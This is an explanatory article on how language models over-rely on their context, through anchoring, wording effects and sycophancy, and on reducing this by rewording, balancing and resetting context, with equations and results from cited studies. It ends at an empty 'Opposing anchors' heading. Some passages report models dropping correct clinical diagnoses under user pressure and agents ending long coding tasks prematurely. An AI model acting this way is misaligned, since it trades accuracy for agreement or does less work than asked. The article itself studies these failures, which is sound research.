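# Randomising Prompts and Resetting Context to Reduce a Language Model's Over-Reliance on What It Is Given

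## What over-reliance on context is, and three ways of countering it

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one fragment of a word at a time, what should follow the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's answer depends on the patterns that training fixed in its parameters (the numbers that make up the program) and on the text it receives when it answers, called the *context*. The context includes instructions, documents, the user's earlier messages and the model's own earlier replies. A model can over-rely on the context by giving it more weight than it deserves. For example, an irrelevant number in an email may lower an estimate, a user's stated opinion may lead the model away from a correct answer, or a mistake in the third reply may be repeated in the tenth. Researchers and developers counter this by varying the wording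 of the question, varying or balancing the material around it, or clearing the context and starting again.

### What the model receives

The model behind an assistant keeps no memory from one reply to the next, although the conversation looks continuous. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that the programmer sends only the new message, but the model still works from the transcript. OpenAI bills all the earlier text in a chain of replies as input again at each step.

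A model's own past replies therefore reach it by the same route as a pasted document. According to Anthropic's guide, the earlier "assistant" turns need not come from Claude, so a programmer can write a reply the model never gave and send it back under the model's name.

### When a shift is justified

Let *x* be a question, *y* an answer and *c* the context under suspicion. The model gives each possible answer a probability, written $p(y \mid x)$ when it sees only the question and $p(y \mid x, c)$ when it also sees *c*. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief shift as the change from the first distribution to the second, and reports such shifts in long sessions of debate and reading. The *context-free answer* is the answer the model gives without *c*.

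A shift in a model's answer towards the context can be correct. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of contradictory information in language processing, describes a model whose training data has Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services. The context states that Matt Garman has held the post since June 2024, so the model should follow the context.

*Over-reliance on context* is a shift away from the context-free answer that the evidential value of the context does not justify. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, makes this exact. For a yes/no question:

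$$\frac{p(\text{yes} \mid x, c)}{p(\text{no} \mid x, c)} = \frac{p(\text{yes} \mid x)}{p(\text{no} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(c \mid \text{yes})}{P(c \mid \text{no})}$$

The last factor measures how much more likely this context would be to appear if the true answer were yes than if it were no. A number from a roulette wheel is equally likely either way, so the factor is 1 and the answer should not change. An official announcement of a new chief executive would be very unlikely to exist if it were false, so the factor is large. For most documents, nobody knows the factor. Experimenters therefore choose cases where it is clear in advance, such as random numbers or documents that experts have already checked.

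### Two error rates from health questions

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, took the second approach. They collected 81 yes/no questions of the kind people search for online ("Can coffee help you lose weight?") that experts had answered from scientific evidence. They then formed 920 pairs of web pages, one arguing for yes and one for no. Every model answered under five conditions: with no page, with the correct page, with the misleading page, and with both pages in each order.

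Two opposite errors are possible, and each has its own rate. The first counts correct answers lost to misleading context:

$$\frac{N(\text{right with no page, wrong with the misleading page})}{N(\text{right with no page})}$$

The second counts wrong answers kept despite correct context:

$$\frac{N(\text{wrong with no page, still wrong with the correct page})}{N(\text{wrong with no page})}$$

The second error is the reverse of over-reliance on context. Zhang and colleagues call it "over-reliance on parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

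Suppose a model answers 100 questions without any context and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. When each question comes with a misleading page, the model now gets 24 of the 80 wrong, a rate of 30%. When each comes with a correct page, it still gets 8 of the 20 wrong, a rate of 40%. The second rate is higher despite covering fewer errors, because it is a share of 20 questions rather than 80.

The same thing happens in the real data. When shown misleading pages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model from Meta, lost 58.7% of its correct answers. When shown correct pages, it kept 66.5% of its wrong ones. For Meditron3-8B, the same model after further training on medical text, the rates were 31.9% and 38.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fail more often by sticking to stored knowledge than by following a misleading page. This is true of the rates but not of the counts. Without a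 page, Meditron3-8B answered about 758 of the 920 instances correctly, so it lost roughly 240 correct answers to misleading pages and kept about 62 wrong ones despite correct pages.

The paper's published rates for lost answers are higher than its other figures imply. After a misleading page, Meditron3-8B switched to a wrong answer on 23.5% of all instances and Llama on 40.3%. Dividing these shares by each model's accuracy with no page gives loss rates of about 28.5% and 51.7%. The ranking of the two models and the reversal in counts are the same with either set of rates.

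Accuracy in all five conditions, in per cent, for these two models and two commercial ones from OpenAI:

| Model | No page | Correct page | Misleading page | Both, correct first | Both, misleading first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

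These figures allow a rough calculation of when a document is worth supplying. A correct page adds 8.7 points to Meditron3-8B's accuracy and a misleading one subtracts 21.6, so supplying one page per question helps only if fewer than about 29% of the pages mislead. For GPT-4o the threshold is about 61%. Llama has no threshold because even correct pages lowered its accuracy. All four models are old, and current ones may have different thresholds.

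One question in the dataset asks whether mobile phones cause cancer. With no page, both small models answered no, Llama with probability 0.72 and Meditron3-8B with 0.74. After a misleading page, Meditron3-8B still answered no, with probability 0.59, but Llama answered yes, with probability 0.87. By Bayes' rule, Meditron3-8B's shift would be correct if the page were about twice as likely to exist when phones cause cancer as when they don't. For Llama's shift, the page would have to be about 17 times as likely, which is high for a web page about health.

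HealthContradict is not a pure measure of over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues told the model to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge" when a page was present, and to use its own knowledge when there was none. A model that followed a misleading page was therefore partly doing as instructed, and they acknowledge that this difference in prompts could affect the results. There is also disagreement about how closely a model should follow supplied text. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) grant that adherence to supplied text may be generally desirable in a field like medicine, but after testing models on counterfactual medical evidence, they judge that models "arguably overemphasize" it.

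### Anchoring and three related effects

The study of irrelevant numbers began with people. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The two psychologists named it anchoring: people start from an initial value and adjust too little. The initial value can also be the person's own. Given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, one group of school pupils gave a median of 2,250, while a second group, shown the same product from 1 upwards, gave 512. The first few multiplications had set the starting point. (The answer is 40,320.)

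For a language model, an *anchor* is a number, opinion or earlier answer in the context that pulls later answers towards it. The model's own previous reply can act as an anchor, as the pupils' half-finished product did. Three other effects resemble anchoring, and an experimenter tells them apart by changing some things and holding others fixed.

To test for anchoring, she changes only the number. *Sycophancy* is agreement with the user at the expense of correctness, so to test for it she keeps the evidence fixed and changes what the user claims or how hard the user pushes. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this with nine frontier models in clinical dialogue, increasing the pressure to see whether a model would abandon a diagnosis that was initially correct. An opinion can act as both an anchor and social pressure, and a single experiment may not separate the two effects.

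A model can be sensitive to wording even when the context contains nothing misleading. To test this, the experimenter replaces *x* with a paraphrase *x′* and compares $p(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x')$, which should be the same. In practice, a phrase often has some meaning that its paraphrase lacks. An engineer at Anthropic described a system in which Claude designs web pages. He found that including the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the grading criteria made the designs look more alike, which he had not fully anticipated.

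The last effect is a loss of accuracy from length alone. The proper test is to pad the context with neutral text and see whether accuracy falls. HealthContradict hints at this effect, since both small models did best when the pages were short, but the longer prompts also contained different pages. Llama's score dropped 7.9 points even with *correct* pages, so a false claim need not have misled it. Length may be partly responsible here too, since the pages averaged more than two thousand words across the dataset.

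### Three interventions on one example

In an invented example, a manager asks a model how many weeks it will take to move her company's database to a new supplier. Earlier in the conversation, she pasted an email about repainting the office that mentions "two weeks". The model would answer ten weeks from the technical details alone, but it answers six with the email in its context. The email has no bearing on the database move, so the whole four-week shift is over-reliance.

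*Prompt randomisation* means asking the same question in several wordings, formats or orders and combining the answers. The manager might ask how many weeks the move will take, then ask in which week it will finish, then put the technical details after the question instead of before it. She would keep the email in the context each time and average the results. Developers can also vary prompts during training, so that the model's answers depend less on the phrasing.

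*Balanced context* pairs each cue with one that points the other way. She could add an equally irrelevant email that mentions forty weeks, or ask the question twice, once below a low number and once below a high one, and take the midpoint of the two answers. The two-page conditions in HealthContradict are balanced in this way, and they show that the order of the cues also matters. GPT-4o scored 13.4 points higher when the correct page came first. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) has since tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, under the same five conditions.

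A *context reset* clears the context and continues in a new one. The manager opens a new conversation and pastes in the technical details but not the email. Those details are the *handoff*, which is the summary, file or rewritten prompt carried into the new context. If she keeps the old conversation open and wants only a second opinion, she can consult a *fresh copy*, a new instance of the same model that sees only the text she chooses for it. A careless handoff can defeat the purpose of a reset. If her notes include "current estimate: six weeks", that estimate becomes a new anchor and preserves the email's effect.

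All three methods have a drawback. If they make the model discount useful context, its answers can lose *coherence*, which is agreement with the earlier decisions, facts and instructions of the same task. Coherence is distinct from *consistency*, which is giving the same answer when someone asks the same question again, in different words or in another session.

### Reset, compaction and an instruction to ignore

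Two common practices resemble a reset but work differently. *Compaction* replaces the earlier part of the context with a summary while the same session continues. An instruction to ignore something only adds a sentence to the existing context. The table compares both practices with the three interventions, using *h* for the handoff, *s(c)* for a summary of the context, *c′* for the balancing material and *i* for the instruction.

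| What the user or developer does | What the answer then depends on | In the manager's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the question | average of $p(y \mid x_j, c)$ over wordings $x_1, \dots, x_k$ | The email stays under every wording |
| Balances the context | $p(y \mid x, c, c')$ | A second email mentions forty weeks |
| Resets | $p(y \mid x, h)$ | Only the technical details remain |
| Compacts | $p(y \mid x, s(c))$ | A summary, which may or may not mention two weeks |
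| Tells the model to ignore the email | $p(y \mid x, c, i)$ | The email and a warning about it |

The same Anthropic engineer found that the difference between a reset and compaction mattered in long coding tasks, where Claude runs for hours with little supervision. He reports that some models began to wrap up their work too early as the context approached what they treated as its limit. Compaction alone did not fix this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it does not give the model a clean slate, so the system needed resets. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, and he dropped the resets. This is one engineer's account of his own system, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the need for a reset depends on the model.

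Compaction can also be hard to inspect. In OpenAI's version, the server can compact a conversation automatically once it passes a set length. The result can retain some earlier messages whole, but it also contains an encrypted item that the company describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The manager could not check whether the result still included the two weeks. If she writes a handoff in plain text, she can read it and delete a number before the new conversation starts.

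Telling the model to ignore the email leaves the figure in its context, so the instruction works only if the model can discount what it has already read. People are poor at this. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects watched the wheel spin and should have known that the number was meaningless, but their estimates still moved toward it.

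## What rewording, balancing and resetting can remove in theory

An equation with four terms shows which part of an answer each method changes. It is an illustration for working through examples, not a description of the computation inside a language model. For a question with a numerical answer,

$$y = f + w(A - f) + u + e$$

Here *y* is the answer the model gives, *f* is its context-free answer and *A* is the anchor. The weight *w* is the share of the distance from *f* to *A* that the answer moves. The term *u* is the effect of the particular wording, and *e* is random variation, which arises because a model usually picks each fragment of text at random from the likely ones. In the manager's example, *w* was 0.5 because the estimate moved half the distance from ten weeks to two.

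A model's context-free answer can be wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 150, the model answers 100 without context, and an anchor moves its answer to 130. Removing the anchor's pull would then make the answer less accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose the context-free answer is 100 and an anchor of 200 pulls the answer 30% of the way towards it. The average answer is 130. Differences in wording add a standard deviation of 6, so most answers fall between about 118 and 142. This example ignores variation due to chance.

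Averaging the answers to nine independent wordings divides that deviation by √9, which cuts it to 2. The average is still 130, because the anchor is in the context every time. The scatter is *variance* and the constant displacement is *bias*, and averaging over wordings reduces only the variance. With *P* wordings and *M* answers to each, the expected squared distance from the context-free answer is

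$$[w(A-f)]^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{PM}$$

where $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations due to wording and chance. Taking the square root, nine wordings reduce the typical distance from 30.6 to 30.1. The nine answers also agree closely, which a user could mistake for a sign that they are right.

Douven (2026) explains in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that averaging cancels partly independent errors and preserves the signal that the estimates share. Averaging therefore also preserves the effect of an anchor that is present under every wording. For example, *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) reports that numbers embedded in images shifted the scores that models gave those images under all four wordings of the prompt, although the size of the effect depended on how the prompt framed the number.

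Chance affects how best to divide a fixed number of model calls among wordings. If wording has a standard deviation of 6 and chance has one of 3, the average of nine answers to one wording has a standard deviation of 6.1, while the average of one answer to each of nine wordings has a standard deviation of 2.2. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) derives the same two variance terms, one for the prompt and one for chance, for a different quantity, and notes that more responses per prompt cannot reduce the prompt term. Which term is larger depends on the task. In *p1* (2026), changing the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the question) moved scores more than chance did on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, but less than chance did on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

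To balance the anchor, the user can ask the question again with an anchor of 40. That run gives 100 − 0.3 × 60 = 82, and the two runs average 106. In general, averaging two runs gives the same result as one run anchored at their midpoint, here 120. The pulls cancel only if the midpoint equals the context-free answer, which would require a second anchor of 0. The user rarely knows the context-free answer, so she can rarely work out the exact anchor she needs. A rough choice still helps, because any second anchor between −200 and 200 brings the average closer to 100 than the original answer of 130.

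She can also solve for the context-free answer. The anchors differ by 160 and the answers by 48, so *w* is 0.3. Putting that into the first run gives (130 − 0.3 × 200) / 0.7 = 100. This works only if *w* is the same for both anchors.

A reset with no handoff removes the anchor, so the answer is 100 on average, but the wording effect remains. If the handoff states "earlier estimate: 130", the answer is 100 + 0.3 × (130 − 100) = 109. Another reset that passes on 109 gives 102.7, because each step keeps 30% of the distance from 100. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) relies on this kind of forgetting. Its experiments repeatedly fed GPT-4's prediction into a new prompt, on the theory that the answers would settle on what the model had learned in training. A handoff can also pass on drift in judgements or goals, but this equation covers only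 numbers.

| Method | Average answer | Deviation from wording | Typical distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run with the anchor of 200 | 130 | 6 | 30.6 |
| Nine independent wordings | 130 | 2 | 30.1 |
| Anchors of 200 and 40, same wording | 106 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Reset, handoff states 130 | 109 | 6 | 10.8 |
| Reset, no handoff | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| Reset, no handoff, nine wordings | 100 | 2 | 2 |

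The weight of 0.3 is invented, and real weights vary widely. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured a similar weight using ratios instead of differences:

$$\frac{\ln(\text{answer with high anchor}) - \ln(\text{answer with low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

When the prompt described the anchors as random numbers, the weight was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 but about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The questions had factual answers, so the anchors should have had little effect on a model that could already answer them correctly. At a weight of 0.95, a model given the anchor of 200 would answer 195, and if a reset passed on 195 as the new anchor, the model would still answer about 190.

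### Wording effects that share a slant

Nine wordings cut the deviation to 2 only if their effects are independent. If every pair of effects has correlation ρ, then *n* wordings are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. At the same correlation, nine wordings would be worth 3.4 and the deviation would be 3.3. No number of wordings could bring it below 2.7. Paraphrases put to a single model may be more or less correlated than different models are.

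Different wordings can also shift the answer in the same direction. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tested prompts with increasing amounts of detail on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found that the amount of detail changed the model's systematic bias as well as its total error. More detail did not always help. If all nine wordings in the worked example raised the answer by 4, the average would be 134, and averaging would not reveal the shift.

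Asking for several estimates in one reply is a weaker substitute for separate runs. Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates this way and points out that they are not independent samples. The format lowered Qwen3-8B's weight on random anchors from about 0.95 to 0.34, but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.04 to 0.20.

For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote replaces the average. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) describes generating paraphrases, collecting an answer to each and returning the most common one. A vote can magnify a bias. If an anchor makes the wrong answer to a yes/no question 60% likely under each wording, a majority vote over nine wordings is wrong 73% of the time, assuming the answers are independent. Voting across different models has a related weakness when the models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose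 the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Unequal and interacting pulls

Opposing anchors can fail to cancel out even when they are equally far from the context-free answer. If that answer is 100, an anchor of 200 that pulls it 30% of the way and an anchor of 0 that pulls it 10% give 130 and 90, which average 110. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that shifts differed widely across six models and sometimes went in the opposite direction from the anchor. The pull also depends on the model's confidence. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident but wrong, and shifted when they had low confidence, even if they were accurate.

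Whether anchors are balanced also depends on the scale. If anchors act on ratios, as in Jhang's measure, an anchor of 200 is balanced around 100 by an anchor of 50. With a weight of 0.3, the two answers are 123 and 81. Their ordinary average is 102, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 100.

For yes/no questions, the natural scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models examples in the context as evidence that adds up in log-odds. This model closely predicted the behaviour of small language models, including sudden changes near 50%. A shift in log-odds that moves a probability from 50% to 73% moves 95% only to 98%. Suppose the context-free probability of yes is 90%, and one cue raises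 the log-odds by 2 while another lowers them by 2. Running the language model with each cue separately gives 98.5% and 55%, which average 77%. Averaging the log-odds instead, one of the methods Douven tested on crowds of models, recovers the 90%.

Placing both cues in the same context raises a further problem, because the second cue acts on an answer that the first has already changed. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, proposed this rule for how a message changes the odds between two answers:

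$$\text{new log-odds} = k \times \text{context-free log-odds} + \text{push of the message}$$

When a model reads a new message, its existing log-odds are multiplied by a factor *k*, and the message adds its own push. Under Bayes' rule, *k* is 1. In nine open-weight models doing arithmetic, the measured values were between 0.20 and 0.65, so new text also weakened the model's own preference. After two messages, the context-free log-odds have a weight of *k*² and the first message's push has a weight of *k*.

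Suppose the probability of yes without context is 75%, *k* = 0.5, and two pages shift the log-odds by 2 in opposite directions. Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 75%. The proposed rule gives 78% if the page favouring yes comes last and 33% if it comes first. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders removes the order effect, but the result is 57% rather than 75% because much of the model's own knowledge has been lost.

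Kawada and Kellis report that presenting messages in sequence produced order effects that favoured the later message, as their rule predicts. On the health questions from the previous section, however, GPT-4o did better when the correct page came first, so the later message does not always have the advantage.

Experiments inside models give another reason to treat the separate terms as a convenient description rather than as separate mechanisms. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. In Gemma-2b, a small model, they ranked heads by how strongly they favoured the context when it contained a single false sentence. Two of the top four had the reverse effect when the context was a coherent false passage. The effects of disabling heads also did not simply add up.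 Disabling three heads that each suppressed the learned answer raised its probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but disabling ten raised it only to 0.14.

### Evidence that balancing or resetting discards

Giving a model equal evidence for both sides can misrepresent the evidence when most of it favours one side. Suppose nine independent studies support a claim and one opposes it, and each study is twice as likely to reach its result if that result is correct than if it is wrong. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives odds of 2⁸ to 1 in favour of the claim, a probability of 99.6%. With only one study from each side, the probability is 50%. Kawada and Kellis prove that independent evidence adds in log-odds for a model that follows Bayes' rule, so the eight omitted studies should count. If all nine supporting studies repeated a single press release, they would count as one source, and showing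 one study from each side would be fair.

A reset also removes useful evidence, which can include wrong numbers. Kawada and Kellis showed models incorrect answers that were close to the right ones. On arithmetic problems that the models almost never solved unaided, this raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems where they were usually right, it lowered the share from 76.3% to 22.4%. Removing such an answer from the context would therefore help on the easier problems and hurt on the hardest.

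### How the presentation of a conflict changes the pull

The worked example gives the anchor a fixed weight, but the same claim can influence a model strongly or weakly depending on how the user presents it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) proposes an explanation for when a model follows a document that contradicts what it learned in training. Earlier studies seemed to disagree, as Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to how the documents were made. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another, which leaves signs of the original in the passage, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false claim.

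The account distinguishes three situations, or regimes, and predicts that a different factor dominates in each:

- When the model sees only a document and a question, the quality of the document matters most.
- When its own answer is also explicitly present, the outcome depends mainly on how well it learned the fact.
- When the prompt tells it which source to use, that instruction dominates.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each subject appeared in the models' training data. Each question came with a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the sentence appeared alone. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, followed by a message saying that a new source disagreed. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the models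 were told to use only the document or only their own knowledge.

Share of answers that followed the false sentence, in per cent:

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
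| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the sentence almost every time. The results fit the predictions for the second and third situations, with two qualifications. Gemini resisted well-known falsehoods only slightly more than obscure ones, and the difference did not hold in every statistical check. DeepSeek's rates after its own answer were low partly because it evaded the question, giving neither answer in about a quarter of its replies in that condition.

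In the equation, these changes alter *w*, whereas a true paraphrase alters only *u*. Adding "use your own knowledge" to one of nine wordings would therefore be a different intervention from rewording. The source named in the prompt has a similar effect. Kawada and Kellis found that all nine models were more likely to adopt a wrong number after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is".

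The account also suggests that a reset could make over-reliance worse if the handoff keeps a false claim but drops the model's earlier, correct answer. For well-known subjects, Claude followed the false sentence 71.7% of the time when its earlier answer was in the conversation, and 98.7% of the time when the sentence appeared alone.

The test has weaknesses. The longer conversation included the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the models more cautious. The one-message version, which told the model "You said" followed by its answer, did not include those words, although Jeripity Venkata says that only the conversation structure changed between the two. The instruction to use the model's own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors, so it told the model about reliability as well as which source to use. The prediction about document quality rests on the earlier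 studies, because the new experiment did not vary quality. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so some of the answers they defended were wrong. The experiment also counted switches between names, not movements in an estimate, and it gives no value of *w* for an anchor such as 200.

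## Experiments with misleading anchors and balanced context

Experimenters can estimate *w*, the fraction of the way an answer moves toward an anchor, by asking the same question after a high number, after a low number and with no number. Psychologists developed this procedure for groups of people. With a language model, experimenters replace each group with a set of repeated runs, each in a new context.

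### The anchoring index

The *anchoring index*, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995, divides the gap between the anchored answers by the gap between the anchors:

$$\frac{\text{median answer after high anchor} - \text{median answer after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. Huang, Bie and colleagues put the usual range for people at 0.4 to 0.6 in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025).

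Suppose a model estimates the number of fjords in Norway. Its median answer is 1,200 with no anchor, 1,800 after an anchor of 2,500 and 1,000 after an anchor of 500. The index is 800 / 2,000, or 0.4. The index does not use the unanchored answer, but without it an experimenter could not tell whether both anchors affected the model's answer or only one. Here the high anchor raised the answer by 600, which is 46% of the 1,300 gap between the unanchored answer and the anchor. The low anchor lowered it by 200, or 29% of the 700 gap.

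Huang and colleagues' question set, SynAnchors, introduces anchors in two ways. In 60 two-step questions, the model first answers whether the true figure is higher or lower than the anchor, then estimates the figure in the same conversation. In 40 others, an unrelated statement comes before the question. For example, the model is told that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then has to give the weight of a pelican.

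People can disagree about what counts as over-reliance in the two-step version. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords has probably chosen a plausible number, so a model that does not know the answer may be right to move its estimate towards that number. Jhang therefore described the same numbers in two ways, as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a "reliable reference source". Subtracting the index for the random numbers from the index for the sourced ones shows whether the model distinguishes between them. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

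### How strongly anchors pull

Huang and colleagues put each question to eleven models, usually 100 times per condition. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the high and low answers differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4. For an irrelevant number, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20% from the unanchored answer. These are the results for six of the models:

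| Model | Index, two-step | Two-step questions anchored (%) | Irrelevant-number questions anchored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.606 | 63.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.394 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 0.321 | 33.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7 | 15.0 |

The last two, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. They had the lowest overall shares of anchored questions among the eleven models, at 22% for Qwen3 and 25% for DeepSeek-R1.

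Both measures ignore the direction of the shift. Some models moved away from the anchor on a few questions, and because Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index, those reversals raise the average. The measure for irrelevant numbers averages the absolute differences between pairs of sampled answers. These differences are rarely all zero, even when the anchor has no effect. If a model's answer was 8 kg half the time and 12 kg the other half, with or without the slot machine, the average difference would be about 21%, just above the threshold. The significance test would usually exclude that case, but it would not exclude a consistent shift in the wrong direction.

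A model's answers may also shift for reasons that have little to do with the anchor. *Anchors in the Machine* divided each prompt into fields and calculated how much each field contributed to the probabilities of the possible answers. In some of the six models it tested, the answers shifted substantially, but the calculation did not clearly attribute the shift to the anchor.

Kraishan (2026) measured anchoring with a signed score in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. The questions come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues built on decisions that managers face. In the first version of each anchoring question, the model estimates a quantity on an 11-point percentage scale. In the second, it compares the quantity with a given number, the anchor, before estimating it. Kraishan subtracted the average answer to the first version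 from the average answer to the second and divided by the length of the scale. A positive score means the answer moved towards the anchor.

All seven models had positive scores, with an average of 0.163, a shift of about a sixth of the scale. The scores ranged from about 0.11 for Qwen3 with thinking to 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking. They cannot be compared with the anchoring index, because Kraishan did not divide by the distance to the anchor.

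Jhang tested newer models on 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, with anchors at one and a half times and two-thirds the true value. Random anchors had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, a preliminary check indicated that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions for a fair test, so Jhang reports their anchoring results only descriptively. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test for a positive index was not significant, but Jhang points out that this does not establish that the effect is absent.

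Recent models may therefore score low because they have learned more facts, not because they are better at resisting anchors. A model that has learned a mountain's height does not need a random number to estimate it, but the same model might still rely on one when estimating next year's sales. Owusu and Feldman found that resistance depends on a model's confidence, not its accuracy, which supports interpreting the low scores cautiously.

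### Warnings, second attempts and extra facts

Lou and Sun (2024) gave GPT models questions with misleading hints, some phrased as facts and others as expert opinions, and the answers shifted with the hints. Their paper, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, reports that three kinds of prompt were not enough to prevent this, all of which leave the hint in the context: an instruction to ignore the hint (the simplest remedy), a request to reason step by step (*chain of thought*), and a request to reflect on the answer.

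Huang and colleagues tried a wider range of remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of questions of both types combined that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Prompt to think carefully about the question | 36.8 | 43.0 |
| Helpful background knowledge, without the answer | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| An extra turn to improve the answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
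| Further training on unanchored conversations | 33.3 | 37.0 |
| Two-phase reasoning prompt | 24.7 | 40.8 |

Both models did worse when asked for a second attempt, possibly because the context then contained two anchors, the original number and the model's own first answer. Adding background knowledge raised Llama's anchored share on the irrelevant-number questions from 29.0% to 62.2%, so extra text evidently doesn't always counterbalance an anchor, even when it is relevant.

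The two-phase prompt instructs the model to choose a standard for judging the question before answering. It had the largest benefit in the table, but only for two-step questions, where the anchored share fell from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. For irrelevant numbers, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. However, the average change in Llama's estimates fell slightly on those questions, so whether the prompt helped Llama there depends on the measure.

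Instructions to disregard something may work better in current models, although the models can overcorrect. In another of Jhang's experiments, models estimated how likely a particular outcome was from a description of an everyday situation. In a separate run, the prompt also included the fact that the outcome had happened, with an instruction to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then gave slightly lower probabilities than when the prompt omitted the outcome. When Jhang removed the instruction but kept the question, Claude's estimates rose by 3.9 percentage points.

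Unlike an anchor, a known outcome does not suggest a number, and Jhang lists the wording of the question as one possible cause of the drop. Even so, the result suggests that telling a model to ignore an email or an opinion is risky. If the influence was smaller than the user feared, the model may overcorrect, and a user who sees only the final answer cannot tell.

### Opposing anchors

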